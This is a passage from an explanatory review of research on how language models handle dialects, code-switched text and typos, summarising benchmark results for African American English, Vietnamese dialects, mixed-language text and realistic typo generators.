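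In the second part of the test, the models wrote the next turn of each conversation. They were told who would speak and roughly what that person would say, but the instructions did not mention dialect. An automatic classifier found at least one of the five features in 5.0% of the turns by Gemini with reasoning, 7.1% of those by Gemini without it and 7.5% of those by GPT-4.1 mini. It found one in 14% of the people's own next turns, but there were only 100 of these, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 22%. Gemini with reasoning recognised AAE best and wrote the least of it, but De Timmerman and colleagues tested too few models to say whether better recognition is associated with less use of AAE.

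Models also use AAE features at different rates than human speakers do. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared text by three models with interviews and tweets. Negative concord appeared about 515 times per 10,000 sentences in the interviews, 231 times in text by Llama, 188 by Gemma and 23 by GPT-4o. Habitual "be" was also rarer in all three models' text. But Llama and Gemma used "ain't" more than the human speakers did, and Gemma and GPT-4o dropped "is" and "are" more often than the people in the interviews did.

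Whether a chatbot should reply in AAE is a separate question. De Timmerman and colleagues regard replies in SAE as a failure to accommodate the speaker, and attribute it to the data and methods developers use to train models. But they also cite evidence that AAE speakers rate chatbots less favourably as the amount of AAE in the replies rises, and that models told to imitate a user's dialect produce more stereotypes and understand the user less well. Users who write in AAE need the model to understand it, but the evidence that they want replies in AAE is much weaker.

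### Other Englishes

Ziems and other colleagues later built Multi-VALUE, a program that applies VALUE's method to 50 varieties of English. Its rules come from eWAVE, an atlas in which linguists have recorded which of 235 grammatical features occur in 77 varieties. Models like RoBERTa also lost accuracy on Multi-VALUE's output.

Rules from the eWAVE atlas have limits beyond those of the AAE rules, because eWAVE does not cover vocabulary or spelling and some of its entries are out of date. When Oh and colleagues asked linguists and other native speakers to re-rate how common its features are in nine national varieties, the new ratings matched eWAVE's for only 34% of features. The raters also judged that a chatbot should avoid up to 90% of a dialect's grammatical features in its own replies, however common those features are among speakers.

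Oh and colleagues then tested whether 17 models could tell the nine varieties apart in conversations. The best scored about 70%. Models often mistook Indian, Irish and Scottish English for British English, and none reached an average of 40% on Canadian English. The low scores on Canadian English are understandable, because Canadian spelling mixes British and American conventions and a short conversation may contain nothing distinctive.

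In a study by Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi, described in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026), models had to supply or choose a missing word in real conversations. They did consistently worse on conversations between speakers of Indian English than on those between speakers of American English.

### Six kinds of Vietnamese

Tran and colleagues built their own test for Vietnamese, whose written standard is close to the northern variety. They took 400 items from four existing tests, which covered recognising emotions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and answering multiple-choice reading questions. Speakers from six regions rewrote each item, which gave 2,400 dialect versions. Ten models answered all of them.

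On average, the dialect versions lowered scores by 2.8 points. GPT-4o had the highest scores and lost only about one point. The averages for each region follow the unfamiliarity of its dialect closely. Perplexity here comes from a small Qwen model, and 1 means that the dialect text is as predictable as the standard text:

| Region | Perplexity relative to standard | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.93 | −0.4 (a gain) |
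| South | 1.49 | 1.8 |
| South-central coast | 1.90 | 2.4 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | 2.2 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | 4.7 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.33 | 6.2 |

The simple explanation that models do badly on text unlike their training data fits Tran and colleagues' results better than it fits Lin and colleagues' results for AAE. The two studies are still compatible, because Tran and colleagues compared dialects with one another and did not test whether typos of equal perplexity would hurt performance as much.

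Scores fell most on answering questions about a passage, by an average of 5.2 points. The speakers rewrote the question and left the passage in standard Vietnamese, so the model had to match words across dialects. Even question words can differ. "Where" is "đâu" in standard Vietnamese and "mô" in much of central Vietnam, and a model that doesn't recognize "mô" cannot tell that the question asks for a place. Mistral 7B's score fell from 54.3 to 30.5 on questions in the dialect of Nghe An and Ha Tinh.

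Two features of the test probably inflate the losses. Tran and colleagues deliberately chose items with many words that vary by region. Their reviewers also judged that 6.5% of the rewrites did not preserve the meaning and that another 21.4% preserved it only partly. These changes in meaning could account for a noticeable part of the average loss of 2.8 points.

### Does training on dialect help?

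RoBERTa recovered from rule-made AAE when Ziems and colleagues trained it on more of the same. For today's models, the evidence is mixed. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, continued the pretraining of three open models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, which includes varieties from India, Nigeria, Jamaica and Hong Kong. They then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions, using ordinary data with no dialect in it. Each cell gives the score before and after both steps:

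| Test | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (SAE) | 68.4 → 64.0 | 52.9 → 49.3 | 62.8 → 50.8 |
| VALUE (AAE) | 56.1 → 65.6 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 |
| Gap | 12.3 → −1.6 | 9.7 → 5.5 | 10.0 → 7.1 |

The gap between SAE and AAE shrank in all three models, but all three got worse on SAE. Llama barely improved on AAE, and Gemma got worse on it, though by less than on SAE. Only Qwen improved on AAE by a useful amount, and it lost 4.4 points on SAE.

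Even Qwen's gain may have little to do with dialect. Its AAE score fell from 56.1 to 50.3 after the extra pretraining, then rose to 65.6 after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Showing that the dialect text helped would require comparing Qwen with a copy that received the same fine-tuning without the extra pretraining. VALUE is also an indirect test of this training, because Painter and colleagues did not design the training for AAE.

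Other studies are more encouraging. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) found that training on dialect data made models that take speech as input more robust, as measured by the ratio of a model's score on dialect to its score on standard Japanese. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on their artificial conversations in nine varieties. Its accuracy at identifying varieties in real text from the International Corpus of English rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. However, recognising a variety is easier to teach than answering questions in it equally well, which this test did not measure.

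Painter and colleagues also tried to make models write in Australian, Indian and northern British English by fine-tuning a version for each dialect on text from Multi-VALUE. When people compared replies from the fine-tuned Llama models with those from the ordinary Llama, they chose the fine-tuned model's reply as more dialectal in 84% of decided cases for Indian English and 87% for northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English, which is no better than chance.

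Some versions were then trained further with a reward for using as many of a dialect's eWAVE features as possible while keeping the meaning. A classifier supplied the reward. Of the three methods compared, the one that produced the highest density of features according to this classifier came last when judges chose the most dialectal. In a separate analysis of the Llama and Qwen replies, it also produced the fewest visible marks of dialect. The models had learned to score well on the classifier, not to write like a speaker of the dialect.

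## What happens when a text mixes two languages?

A sentence in a dialect follows one grammar, even if a model knows that grammar poorly. A code-switched sentence draws on two. Here is an invented example in Hindi and English, with the Hindi in Roman letters, as people often type it:

- "Priya ne kal party mein sabko birthday cake diya tha." (Priya gave everyone birthday cake at the party yesterday.)

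"Party", "birthday" and "cake" are English, but the grammar is Hindi. The verb comes at the end, and "mein" ("at") follows "party", while an English preposition would come before it. Many linguists call Hindi the matrix language of this sentence because it supplies the grammatical frame, and English the embedded language because its words fill places in that frame.

### Where people switch

People don't switch languages at random points in a sentence. In 1980 the linguist Shana Poplack proposed the Equivalence Constraint, which holds that switches tend to occur where the two languages have the same word order. *Language Modeling for Code-Mixing* (Pratapa, Bhat and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with English and Spanish. "Lives in una casa blanca" ("a white house") is acceptable because both languages put the preposition before the noun phrase. "Lives in una casa white" is not, because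 Spanish puts the colour after the noun and English puts it before. A program that replaces random words with their translations produces many phrases like this.

Pratapa and colleagues generated English-Spanish mixtures from tweets and trained a small language model on them and real tweets. Mixtures that obeyed the constraint helped the model predict real mixed tweets, provided that the researchers sampled them suitably and presented the training data in a certain order. Random mixtures did not help. This is indirect evidence that bilingual people follow something like the constraint, at least when the two languages have fairly similar grammars.

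The idea of a matrix language is more disputed. In *A Survey of Code-switching*, Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues (2023) give the example "I love Horlicks maar hier's niks" ("but there's nothing there"), which has one clause in English and one in Afrikaans, so neither language frames the whole sentence. They report that different methods of identifying the matrix language agree reliably only on sentences with simple insertions. Languages can also mix within a word, as when a bilingual child in Germany, describing her teacher, used "Name-si", a German noun with a Turkish possessive ending.

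### Measuring the mixture

Das and Gambäck (2014), in *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text*, introduced the Code-Mixing Index (CMI). If a message has $n$ tokens, of which $u$ belong to no particular language (names, abbreviations, emoticons), and $w_i$ words in language $i$, then

$$\text{CMI} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\max_i w_i}{n-u}\right)$$

The example about Priya has one name, six Hindi tokens and three English tokens, so its index is 100 × (1 − 6/9) = 33.3. A message in one language scores 0, and a message in two languages scores at most 50 because the more common language supplies at least half of the words.

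The average code-mixing index depends on whether unmixed messages are included. In Das and Gambäck's English-Bengali chat messages, the average was 24.5 for messages that mixed languages and 5.2 for all messages, since 79% of them didn't mix languages.

The index also doesn't depend on word order. Six Hindi words followed by three English ones would score 33.3 too, although the language would change only once. Pratapa and colleagues therefore also use the switch-point fraction, the share of word boundaries at which the language changes. The ten tokens about Priya have nine boundaries, and the language changes at four of them (kal/party, party/mein, sabko/birthday, cake/diya), which gives 0.44. If all the Hindi words came first, the fraction would be 0.11.

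Both measures depend on how researchers label individual words. "Party" is so common in Hindi conversation that one could count it as a borrowed Hindi word. The index for the example then falls to 22.2 and the switch-point fraction to 0.22. Some researchers also calculate the index with a different formula, so values from two papers are comparable only if the formulas match. Pratapa and colleagues add the number of switches to the number of words outside the most common language, which gives 0.78 for the example, where the original formula gives 0.33.

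### Was multilingual pretraining enough?

Until 2020, researchers tested mixed-language text one task and one language pair at a time. That year, two groups published collections of tests. *LinCE* (Aguilar, Kar and Solorio, 2020) combined ten existing datasets, mostly of social-media posts, in four language pairs: English with Spanish, Hindi or Nepali, and Modern Standard Arabic with Egyptian Arabic. Models had to identify the language of each word, label parts of speech, find names and judge sentiment. Multilingual BERT (mBERT), a version of BERT pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, identified the language of 98.5% of the words in Spanish-English posts, but chose the right sentiment, out of three options, for only 60.2% of posts.

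Many posts in LinCE use only one language. In the Spanish-English set for finding names, 17,466 of 67,223 posts mix the two, so a model could score quite well there while handling mixed posts badly.

Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2020), in *GLUECoS*, covered only English-Hindi and English-Spanish but added two harder tasks in English-Hindi, answering questions and judging whether a statement follows from a conversation. (Their Code-Mixing Index values run up to 150, so they evidently used a different formula from the original.) They also continued mBERT's pretraining on millions of generated mixed-language examples and a small number of real ones. This improved its scores on most tasks, for example from 66.0 to 69.3 on Spanish-English sentiment. On the conversation task, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.1%, compared with about 50% for guessing. That test has only 130 items, so the gain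 amounts to fewer than three more correct answers, but even the higher score shows that these models did the task poorly.

A year later, Winata, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2021), in *Are Multilingual Models Effective in Code-Switching?*, compared pretrained multilingual models with a much smaller system. It combined ready-made word vectors from several languages with vectors for word fragments and letters. The scores are averages over five LinCE tests:

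| Model | Parameters (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 108 | 75.8 |
| mBERT | 177 | 77.1 |
| Combined vectors | 36 | 77.6 |
| XLM-R, smaller version | 278 | 78.8 |
| Combined vectors, several copies voting | 45 | 79.2 |
| XLM-R, larger version | 565 | 81.0 |

Winata and colleagues concluded that multilingual pretraining doesn't guarantee good results on mixed text. The larger XLM-R beat the voting system by less than two points, with about 13 times as many parameters. BERT, which was pretrained on English alone, came within 1.3 points of mBERT and beat it on both Hindi-English tests. A likely reason, according to Doğruöz and colleagues, is that mBERT learned its 104 languages mainly from separate monolingual texts and saw little or no mixing.

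These studies used models fine-tuned for one task at a time. *Multilingual Large Language Models Are Not (Yet) Code-Switchers* (2023) tested large generative models and concluded that they are not yet code-switchers. The 2020 and 2021 results do not measure a robustness gap, because neither LinCE nor GLUECoS contains the same items in a single language.

### Foreign words in English, English words elsewhere

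In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made matched versions of three tests that exist in several languages: Belebele (questions about a passage), MMLU (general knowledge) and XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced nouns in each English item with their Arabic, German, French or Chinese equivalents, with instructions to keep the sentence grammatical. The researchers then put English nouns into texts in the other four languages. The eight models tested had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and one, ALLaM, was built for Arabic.

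The table shows the percentage of correct answers over all three tests for English and Arabic:

| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic | Arabic with English nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 54 | 47 | 37 | 45 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 56 | 49 | 40 | 48 |
| ALLaM, 7B | 58 | 55 | 51 | 52 |
| Mistral, 7B | 57 | 47 | 35 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 61 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 59 | 48 | 38 | 44 |
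| Llama 3.1, 70B | 70 | 66 | 61 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 69 | 65 | 63 | 66 |

Foreign nouns in English text always lowered scores, while English nouns in text in other languages usually raised them. Of the 32 combinations of a model and a language that received English nouns, 24 improved, including every model in Arabic. Seven stayed the same, and one got worse (Qwen 7B in Chinese, by a point).

The most likely explanation is that all these models, including the one built for Arabic, handle English best. An English noun in an Arabic question replaces a word the model handles less well. The gains were largest for models that were weak in the non-English language, which fits this explanation. Mistral gained 13 points in Arabic and ALLaM gained 1.

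Mixing languages also seems to lower scores slightly in itself. Qwen 72B scored 69 in English and 68 in French, but 65 on English text with French nouns. Weakness in French can't explain a score below both, though errors in Claude's substitutions might account for part of the drop.

Replacing a random 20% or so of the words in English text lowered scores by an average of 5.0 points over all models and languages, and replacing nouns lowered them by 5.6, although Mohamed and colleagues had expected random replacement to do more harm than grammatical replacement. This doesn't show that grammar is irrelevant to models, because nouns carry much of a question's content, while random replacement often falls on words like "the". Misspelled nouns and adjectives had similarly hurt BERT more than misspelled grammatical words. A fair test would replace the same words in both conditions and vary only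 whether the result is grammatical.

Adding more languages did not reliably lower scores. On MMLU, Llama 70B scored 77 in English, 72 with a mix of Arabic and Chinese nouns, and 70 with nouns from all four languages. Several smaller models did no worse with four languages than with two.

### Warning the model or training it

Mohamed and colleagues tried two remedies for the losses in English text, one of which was an instruction telling the model that the input mixed English with another language. Qwen 72B's score rose from 65 to 72 on English with Chinese nouns, and Llama 70B's fell from 67 to 50. Llama 3B's fell to between 31 and 34 in all four mixtures, about what guessing would give on tests with three or four options. A drop to near chance suggests that the instruction disrupted how the model answered, not how well it understood the words.

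Qwen 72B's score of 72 is even higher than its 69 on plain English, but the plain English questions came without an extra instruction. Perhaps Qwen does better with any extra instruction.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried fine-tuning. They trained Llama 8B on about 14,600 examples made from TED talks, in which the model had to produce a mixed sentence from an English sentence and its translation. Accuracy on mixed tests, which had fallen by up to 11 points, rose by 3 or 4. They call fine-tuning the more reliable remedy, and for Llama 8B it was, since the instruction lowered that model's scores. But they fine-tuned only this one model, so there is little evidence that fine-tuning works more consistently across models.

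### Facts, reasoning and writing in 2026

A larger test followed in January 2026. For *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 take English questions with short factual answers and mix each with one of 12 languages. Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu appear both in their own scripts and in Roman letters, which makes 16 variants. GPT-5.2 wrote each question in four ways: with random switches, with switches that seemed natural, with English grammar as the frame, and with the other language's grammar as the frame. An English frame would give something like "Priya gave sabko birthday cake at the party kal", and a Hindi frame something like the sentence at the start of this section.

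Eleven models answered the questions, and native speakers rated the writing of 100 questions per language from 1 to 5:

| Version | Models' average F1 | Naturalness | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 16.9 | | |
| English grammar | 14.9 | 2.99 | 3.98 |
| Random switches | 14.5 | 3.53 | 4.27 |
| Natural switches, no grammar rule | 14.6 | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| Other language's grammar | 14.4 | 3.88 | 4.45 |

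Winata and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of about 11% in relative terms. That is only a little over 2 points, because the questions ask for obscure facts and most models got most of them wrong in English too. GPT-4.1, the strongest model, fell from 40.1 to 36.8, and GPT-OSS 120B fell from 28.3 to 22.2. Some of the weakest models lost almost nothing, but their English scores were already low.

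These results don't necessarily contradict the gains that Mohamed and colleagues found from adding English words to other languages, because the baselines differ. Winata and colleagues compare mixtures with pure English, while those gains are relative to pure Arabic, German, French or Chinese. In the table for English and Arabic, every mixed score lies between the two pure ones, so mixing looks harmful compared with pure English and helpful compared with pure Arabic.

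In all 16 variants, native speakers found the version with the other language's grammar more natural than the one with English grammar. The gap was widest for French, at 3.22 against 1.09. On average, the models did only half a point better with English grammar, and that version was the best of the four for only five of the eleven models. The native speakers' preference is therefore much better established than the models' advantage with English grammar.

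Script also affects scores, and the effect differs by model. On Bengali-English questions, GPT-OSS 20B scored 17.7 when the Bengali was in its own script and 11.8 when it was in Roman letters, while Llama 3.3 scored 15.8 in Bengali script and 17.4 in Roman letters. Annotators said that people mostly use Roman letters when they mix Hindi and English informally, so a test in Hindi script alone would miss the usual form.

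Winata and colleagues also examined the step-by-step reasoning that some models write out before answering. This reasoning was always in English, even when most of the question was not. It contained more errors on mixed questions than on English ones, most often unsupported claims and unjustified leaps. However, another language model, GPT-OSS 120B, found and classified the errors, and it may make more mistakes when it judges reasoning about mixed text.

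A chatbot that code-switches needs to know when to switch, and it can write well-formed sentences without knowing this. People switch to quote someone, to soften or strengthen a point, or to show that they belong to a group. Doğruöz and colleagues cite a study of 430,000 tweets in which Hindi-English bilinguals preferred Hindi for negative feelings. They also describe an experiment in which bilingual users preferred a Hindi-English chatbot that copied their own pattern of switching. But some bilingual groups don't mix their languages. Saraswat Brahmins in southern India speak Konkani and Kannada fluently but keep them apart, so a chatbot that mixed the two would suit them badly. *CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the switches in twelve models' stories suited the context and added something, and found that the models' ability was real but uneven.

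### Do generated mixtures stand in for real ones?

Both of the recent studies with matched versions used mixtures written by a language model, so the results may not carry over to what bilingual people type. Generated text can switch languages more often than real text even when it is grammatical. In the real mixed tweets that Pratapa and colleagues used, the language changed at about 10% of word boundaries, compared with 35% in their generated sentences, all of which were grammatical under the constraint.

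Real mixtures are also more varied than noun replacement. In the student chats that Das and Gambäck analysed, 55% to 60% of the Hindi or Bengali material appeared inside mixed sentences, and 32% to 37% was in whole sentences of Hindi or Bengali. About 8% involved words that combined one of these languages with English, such as "admirer der", an English noun with a Bengali plural ending. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that more complex switching might hurt models more than their noun replacements did. Romanised Hindi also has no standard spelling, so people spell it in many ways, and a transliteration program is probably more consistent.

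Frequent switches and unnatural English frames probably make the tests harder than real mixed-language text, while tidy spelling and simple nouns make them easier. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

One reason to use generated mixtures is practical. *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026) tested search systems on English mixed with nine other languages, a scale at which human rewriting was not feasible. A model built mainly for English lost roughly 10 to 15 points, and its score for ranking search results in mixed Japanese fell from 60.2 to 25.8. Results on the researchers' other test set followed the same pattern. Clumsy mixing alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

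There is some evidence that generated text can replace real text in training. In *From Machine Translation to Code-Switching* (2021), mBERT's accuracy on the GLUECoS task about conversations rose from 57.9 to 59.7 after extra pretraining on 21,000 real mixed-language sentences, and to 59.6 with generated ones. But scores varied by about a point from run to run. Text that is useful for training also isn't necessarily realistic enough for testing.

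Models score best on the pure English versions, so the finding that they handle English best doesn't depend much on how realistic the mixtures are. Measuring how much performance real bilingual users lose would require realistic mixtures. Researchers would need bilingual people to ask each question in their own mixture and again in each language alone, much as AAE speakers rewrote problems for Lin and colleagues.

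## Did pretraining and scale make models robust?

Larger models usually score higher than smaller ones on both noisy and clean text. Whether pretraining and scale raised scores on noisy text is therefore a separate question from whether they reduced the drop in score from clean to noisy text.

Within one family of models, a larger model can score much higher on noisy text and still lose about as many points to the noise as a smaller one. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, the study that collected typos from Wikipedia's edit history, tested how well five sizes of Google's mT5 judge whether one sentence follows from another. With misspellings in the sentences, the largest version (13 billion parameters) scored 82.9 and the smallest (300 million) scored 64.6, so the largest is a much better choice for people who mistype. But the misspellings lowered the largest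 version's score by 4.4 points and the smallest's by 4.5.

### Pretraining and unfamiliar text

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared models from before and after the arrival of BERT. (Hendrycks had also helped to create ImageNet-C.) They trained 13 models on one kind of text and tested them on another, using seven datasets:

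- two sets of film reviews, one of short reviews by critics and one of long reviews by the public
- restaurant reviews, grouped by cuisine
- Amazon reviews, grouped by product
- pairs of sentences to rate for similarity, from news stories and picture captions
- questions about news articles, from CNN and the Daily Mail
- pairs of sentences in which one may follow from the other, from phone calls, face-to-face conversations and letters

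The older models started from word counts or ready-made word vectors. The newer ones, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were transformers, the design nearly all large language models now use, and had been pretrained on whole texts. On sentence similarity, the score of an LSTM (an older network that reads a sentence word by word) fell by more than 35% on the unfamiliar kind of text, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. BERT learned the last task from phone calls and scored 81.4% on other phone calls, 80.8% on conversations and 82.3% on letters.

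A higher score on unfamiliar text probably means the second set of items was a little easier, since the two sets aren't versions of the same items. The models can still be compared with each other because they were all given the same tests.

The pretrained models were also better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews, gave them other kinds of text as well, and flagged any text that a classifier labelled with low confidence. They set the confidence threshold to flag 95% of the unfamiliar texts, then counted how many ordinary film reviews were also flagged. When the unfamiliar texts were newsgroup posts, the older models wrongly flagged nearly all the reviews. The pretrained models always did better than chance, though they still made many errors.

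Pretraining helped, but making the pretrained models larger did not. The larger versions of BERT and its relative ALBERT had gaps as wide as the smaller ones. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, was less robust. RoBERTa lost less than the large BERT. This may be because it learned from more, and more varied, text, which is one of the biggest differences between the two, but they differ in other ways too. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe, an older set of word vectors, was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion.

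All of these shifts were changes of genre, topic or source, and none added typos or dialect. Reviews of Italian restaurants presumably contain about as many typos as reviews of Chinese ones. Robustness to a new genre also didn't carry over to misspellings. In Moradi and Samwald's typo tests a year later, RoBERTa lost slightly more performance than BERT.

### Noise in the labels

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, found pretrained transformers less robust than some older models to wrong labels in the training data. They marked positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, leaving the text of the reviews and the test labels unchanged. Because they call this "noisy data", their result seems to contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, but it measures how well a model learns from badly labelled examples and has little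 bearing on typos or dialect.

The experiment shows that a model can lose less accuracy to noise than another model and still be less accurate on the noisy data. With 30% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.7%, while that of a simple model that adds up word vectors fell from 80.8% to 80.5%. Mishra and colleagues score models higher for smaller changes in accuracy, so the simple model ranked first of the ten they tested, although RoBERTa was still eight points more accurate on the same mislabeled data.

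### A typo program that imitates typists

The widest test of model size and typos comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose typo program is MulTypo. Suppose it has to put typos into "My landlord is still holding my deposit" at a rate of 10%:

1. It works out the number of typos. Seven words at 10% gives 0.7, which rounds to one.
2. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because people make more mistakes in long words. "Landlord" has a 19% chance and each two-letter word about 10%. Digits and number words such as "three" are off limits.
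3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter is never chosen, the second rarely, and the chance rises steadily towards the end.
4. It picks a kind of error. A wrong key, a missing letter and a swap each have a 28.25% chance, and an extra letter has 15.25%. A wrong key is always the one immediately to the left or right of the intended key. A swap needs two letters that different hands type, so "landlrod" can occur and "landlodr" cannot.

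If the text needs more typos, the program halves the weight of the word it has just altered and starts again from step 2.

To check how natural MulTypo's typos look, Zhao and colleagues showed at least 15 people per language 30 sentences with typos. Half came from MulTypo and half from a cruder program that made the same four kinds of error but ignored the keyboard layout. On average, the English raters judged 10 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the cruder program's. Raters judged MulTypo's sentences natural significantly more often in 11 of the 12 languages. In Arabic the cruder program scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the raters saw no real typos, the study shows only that MulTypo's errors look more plausible than random ones, not that people would mistake them for real ones.

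### Size, in two measures

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, each in three sizes between 1 and 13 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning (the extra training that teaches a pretrained model to follow requests). They put typos only in the test items and left the instructions clean. The table shows what typos in 10% of words cost the instruction-tuned models, averaged over five tasks and all the languages each task covered. The first number in each cell is the relative drop, and the second is the same loss in points:

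| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% / 2.4 | 5.7% / 2.9 | 3.7% / 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 9.5% / 1.7 | 7.9% / 2.5 | 4.3% / 1.7 |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% / 1.7 | 8.2% / 4.0 | 5.7% / 2.9 |

As with Gemma 3, the relative drop for OLMo 2 shrinks as the models grow, while the loss in points shows no trend. Zhao and colleagues read this as a mild gain in robustness, which seems fair for these two families. If typos spoiled the same share of questions for every model, better models would lose more points because they have more right answers to lose, but the larger Gemma and OLMo models did not lose more. Qwen3 shows no gain with size on either measure.

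Other studies of small open models also found no reliable benefit from size. One kind of Korean typo hurt the larger of Lee and Lee's two EXAONE models more than the smaller. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that typos lowered scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU and that larger models were not reliably more robust. On a harder, more specialised set of questions, it found no clear trend, and a few models improved slightly.

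### Tasks, tuning and languages

Typos barely affected scores on Zhao and colleagues' inference task, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen3's score hardly changed with typos in 10% of words. Accuracy fell most on arithmetic word problems, where Qwen3 dropped from about 40% to about 27% with typos in 70% of words. One reason is that a model needs nearly every detail to solve a word problem, while judging two sentences may depend on a few words. Scores on the inference task also had less room to fall, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored only about 56% with light typos and guessing among the three answers gives 33%.

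Results were similar on harder mathematics. On 60 competition problems in each of five languages, the largest Qwen3 model was more robust than the smaller ones but still lost accuracy as typos increased.

Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust. The tuned Gemma models' arithmetic scores fell from about 48 to 33 when 40% of words had typos, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as untuned ones. Similarly, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen3 but left the gap between clean and misspelled text almost unchanged.

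Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust to typos in English and other languages that use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training data. Gemma's results fit this conclusion, with a gain of 2% on English with typos and losses of 10.6% on Bengali and 11.9% on Russian. Qwen3's results fit less well, because it lost 5.6% on English, more than on French, German, Russian or Arabic, though it did lose 17.5% on Bengali. The averages cover different tasks in different languages, so small differences between languages mean little.

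### Are realistic typos easier?

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the cruder program usually hurt performance more than MulTypo at the same typo rate, especially in arithmetic. They suggest that the models' pretraining data contained typos like MulTypo's. If so, tests with random letters overstate how much real typos hurt models, and web-scale pretraining has already made models more robust to them.

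The real errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history don't support this well. In 15 comparisons on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma (five tasks at three typo rates), they lowered scores more than MulTypo's errors in 13 and more than the cruder program's in 7, so they were about as harmful as the crude errors. Some of the Wikipedia errors are whole-word swaps, which may account for part of the damage.

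In a more tightly controlled comparison, realistic typos did slightly less harm than random ones. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, replaced the same number of letters with either neighbouring keys or random letters. On average across five open models and six tests, neighbouring keys lowered scores by 3.1 points and random letters by 3.6.

### Nine models and Wikipedia's misspellings

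The Wikipedia study itself tested older and smaller models than Zhao and colleagues did, but with a wider range of designs. Its researchers fine-tuned nine models on clean text in six languages, then put their collected misspellings, each one letter away from the correct word, into the test sentences. This altered 9% to 15% of the words. For finding names, they had to use a program that imitates keyboard slips, because Wikipedia's editors rarely misspell names. The table gives the average score on clean text and the points lost:

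| Model | Parameters | Inference: clean | Points lost | Finding names: clean | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 179 million | 77.1 | 6.5 | 90.2 | 3.9 |
| XLM-R | 279 million | 79.9 | 6.1 | 88.2 | 3.4 |
| mT5 | 300 million | 69.1 | 4.5 | 38.1 | 2.0 |
| mT5 | 580 million | 79.5 | 5.9 | 48.3 | 2.2 |
| mT5 | 1.2 billion | 83.8 | 5.5 | 52.6 | 2.1 |
| mT5 | 3.7 billion | 86.0 | 5.1 | 48.8 | 2.6 |
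| BLOOM | 7 billion | 85.1 | 5.4 | 58.1 | 8.3 |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 87.0 | 5.7 | 50.7 | 4.7 |
| mT5 | 13 billion | 87.3 | 4.4 | 45.2 | 1.9 |

(The BLOOM and Falcon averages cover fewer languages.)

Averaged over these two tasks and a third, sorting requests by intent, the models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points. The largest mT5 lost least, and the study concludes that the mT5 models are the most robust. Much of their advantage in robustness comes from finding names, which they did badly even on clean text. On that task the largest mT5 lost 1.9 points from a score of 45.2 and mBERT lost 3.9 from 90.2, so each lost 4.3% of its clean-text score.

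The inference results are better evidence about the effect of size. From the 580-million-parameter version of mT5 upwards, each larger version scored higher on clean text and lost fewer points on noisy text. The 300-million version is an exception. The paper's text describes it as the most vulnerable mT5, but its average loss is the second smallest of all nine models, probably because it got fewer answers right on clean text.

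The study's results also differ from Zhao and colleagues' on which tasks and languages suffer most. In this study, inference lost the most, and intent sorting lost less than one point. The inference sentence pairs are about three times as long as the intent requests, so they contained about three times as many misspelled words. The fine-tuned models were also good at inference and had more to lose than Zhao and colleagues' models. English suffered more than most of the other languages, perhaps because about twice as many of the English misspellings fell on verbs. Neither study settles which language is the most fragile, because the answer depends on which words a program alters.

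Training BLOOM on misspelled text narrowed the gap between its scores for finding English names in clean and misspelled text from 6.1 points to 3.4. Most of the narrowing came from a drop in the clean-text score, from 45.7 to 43.5, while the misspelled-text score rose only from 39.6 to 40.1. The training worked better in Spanish, where it raised the score on misspelled text by 2.7 points and lowered the score on clean text by 2.0.

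### More data rather than more parameters

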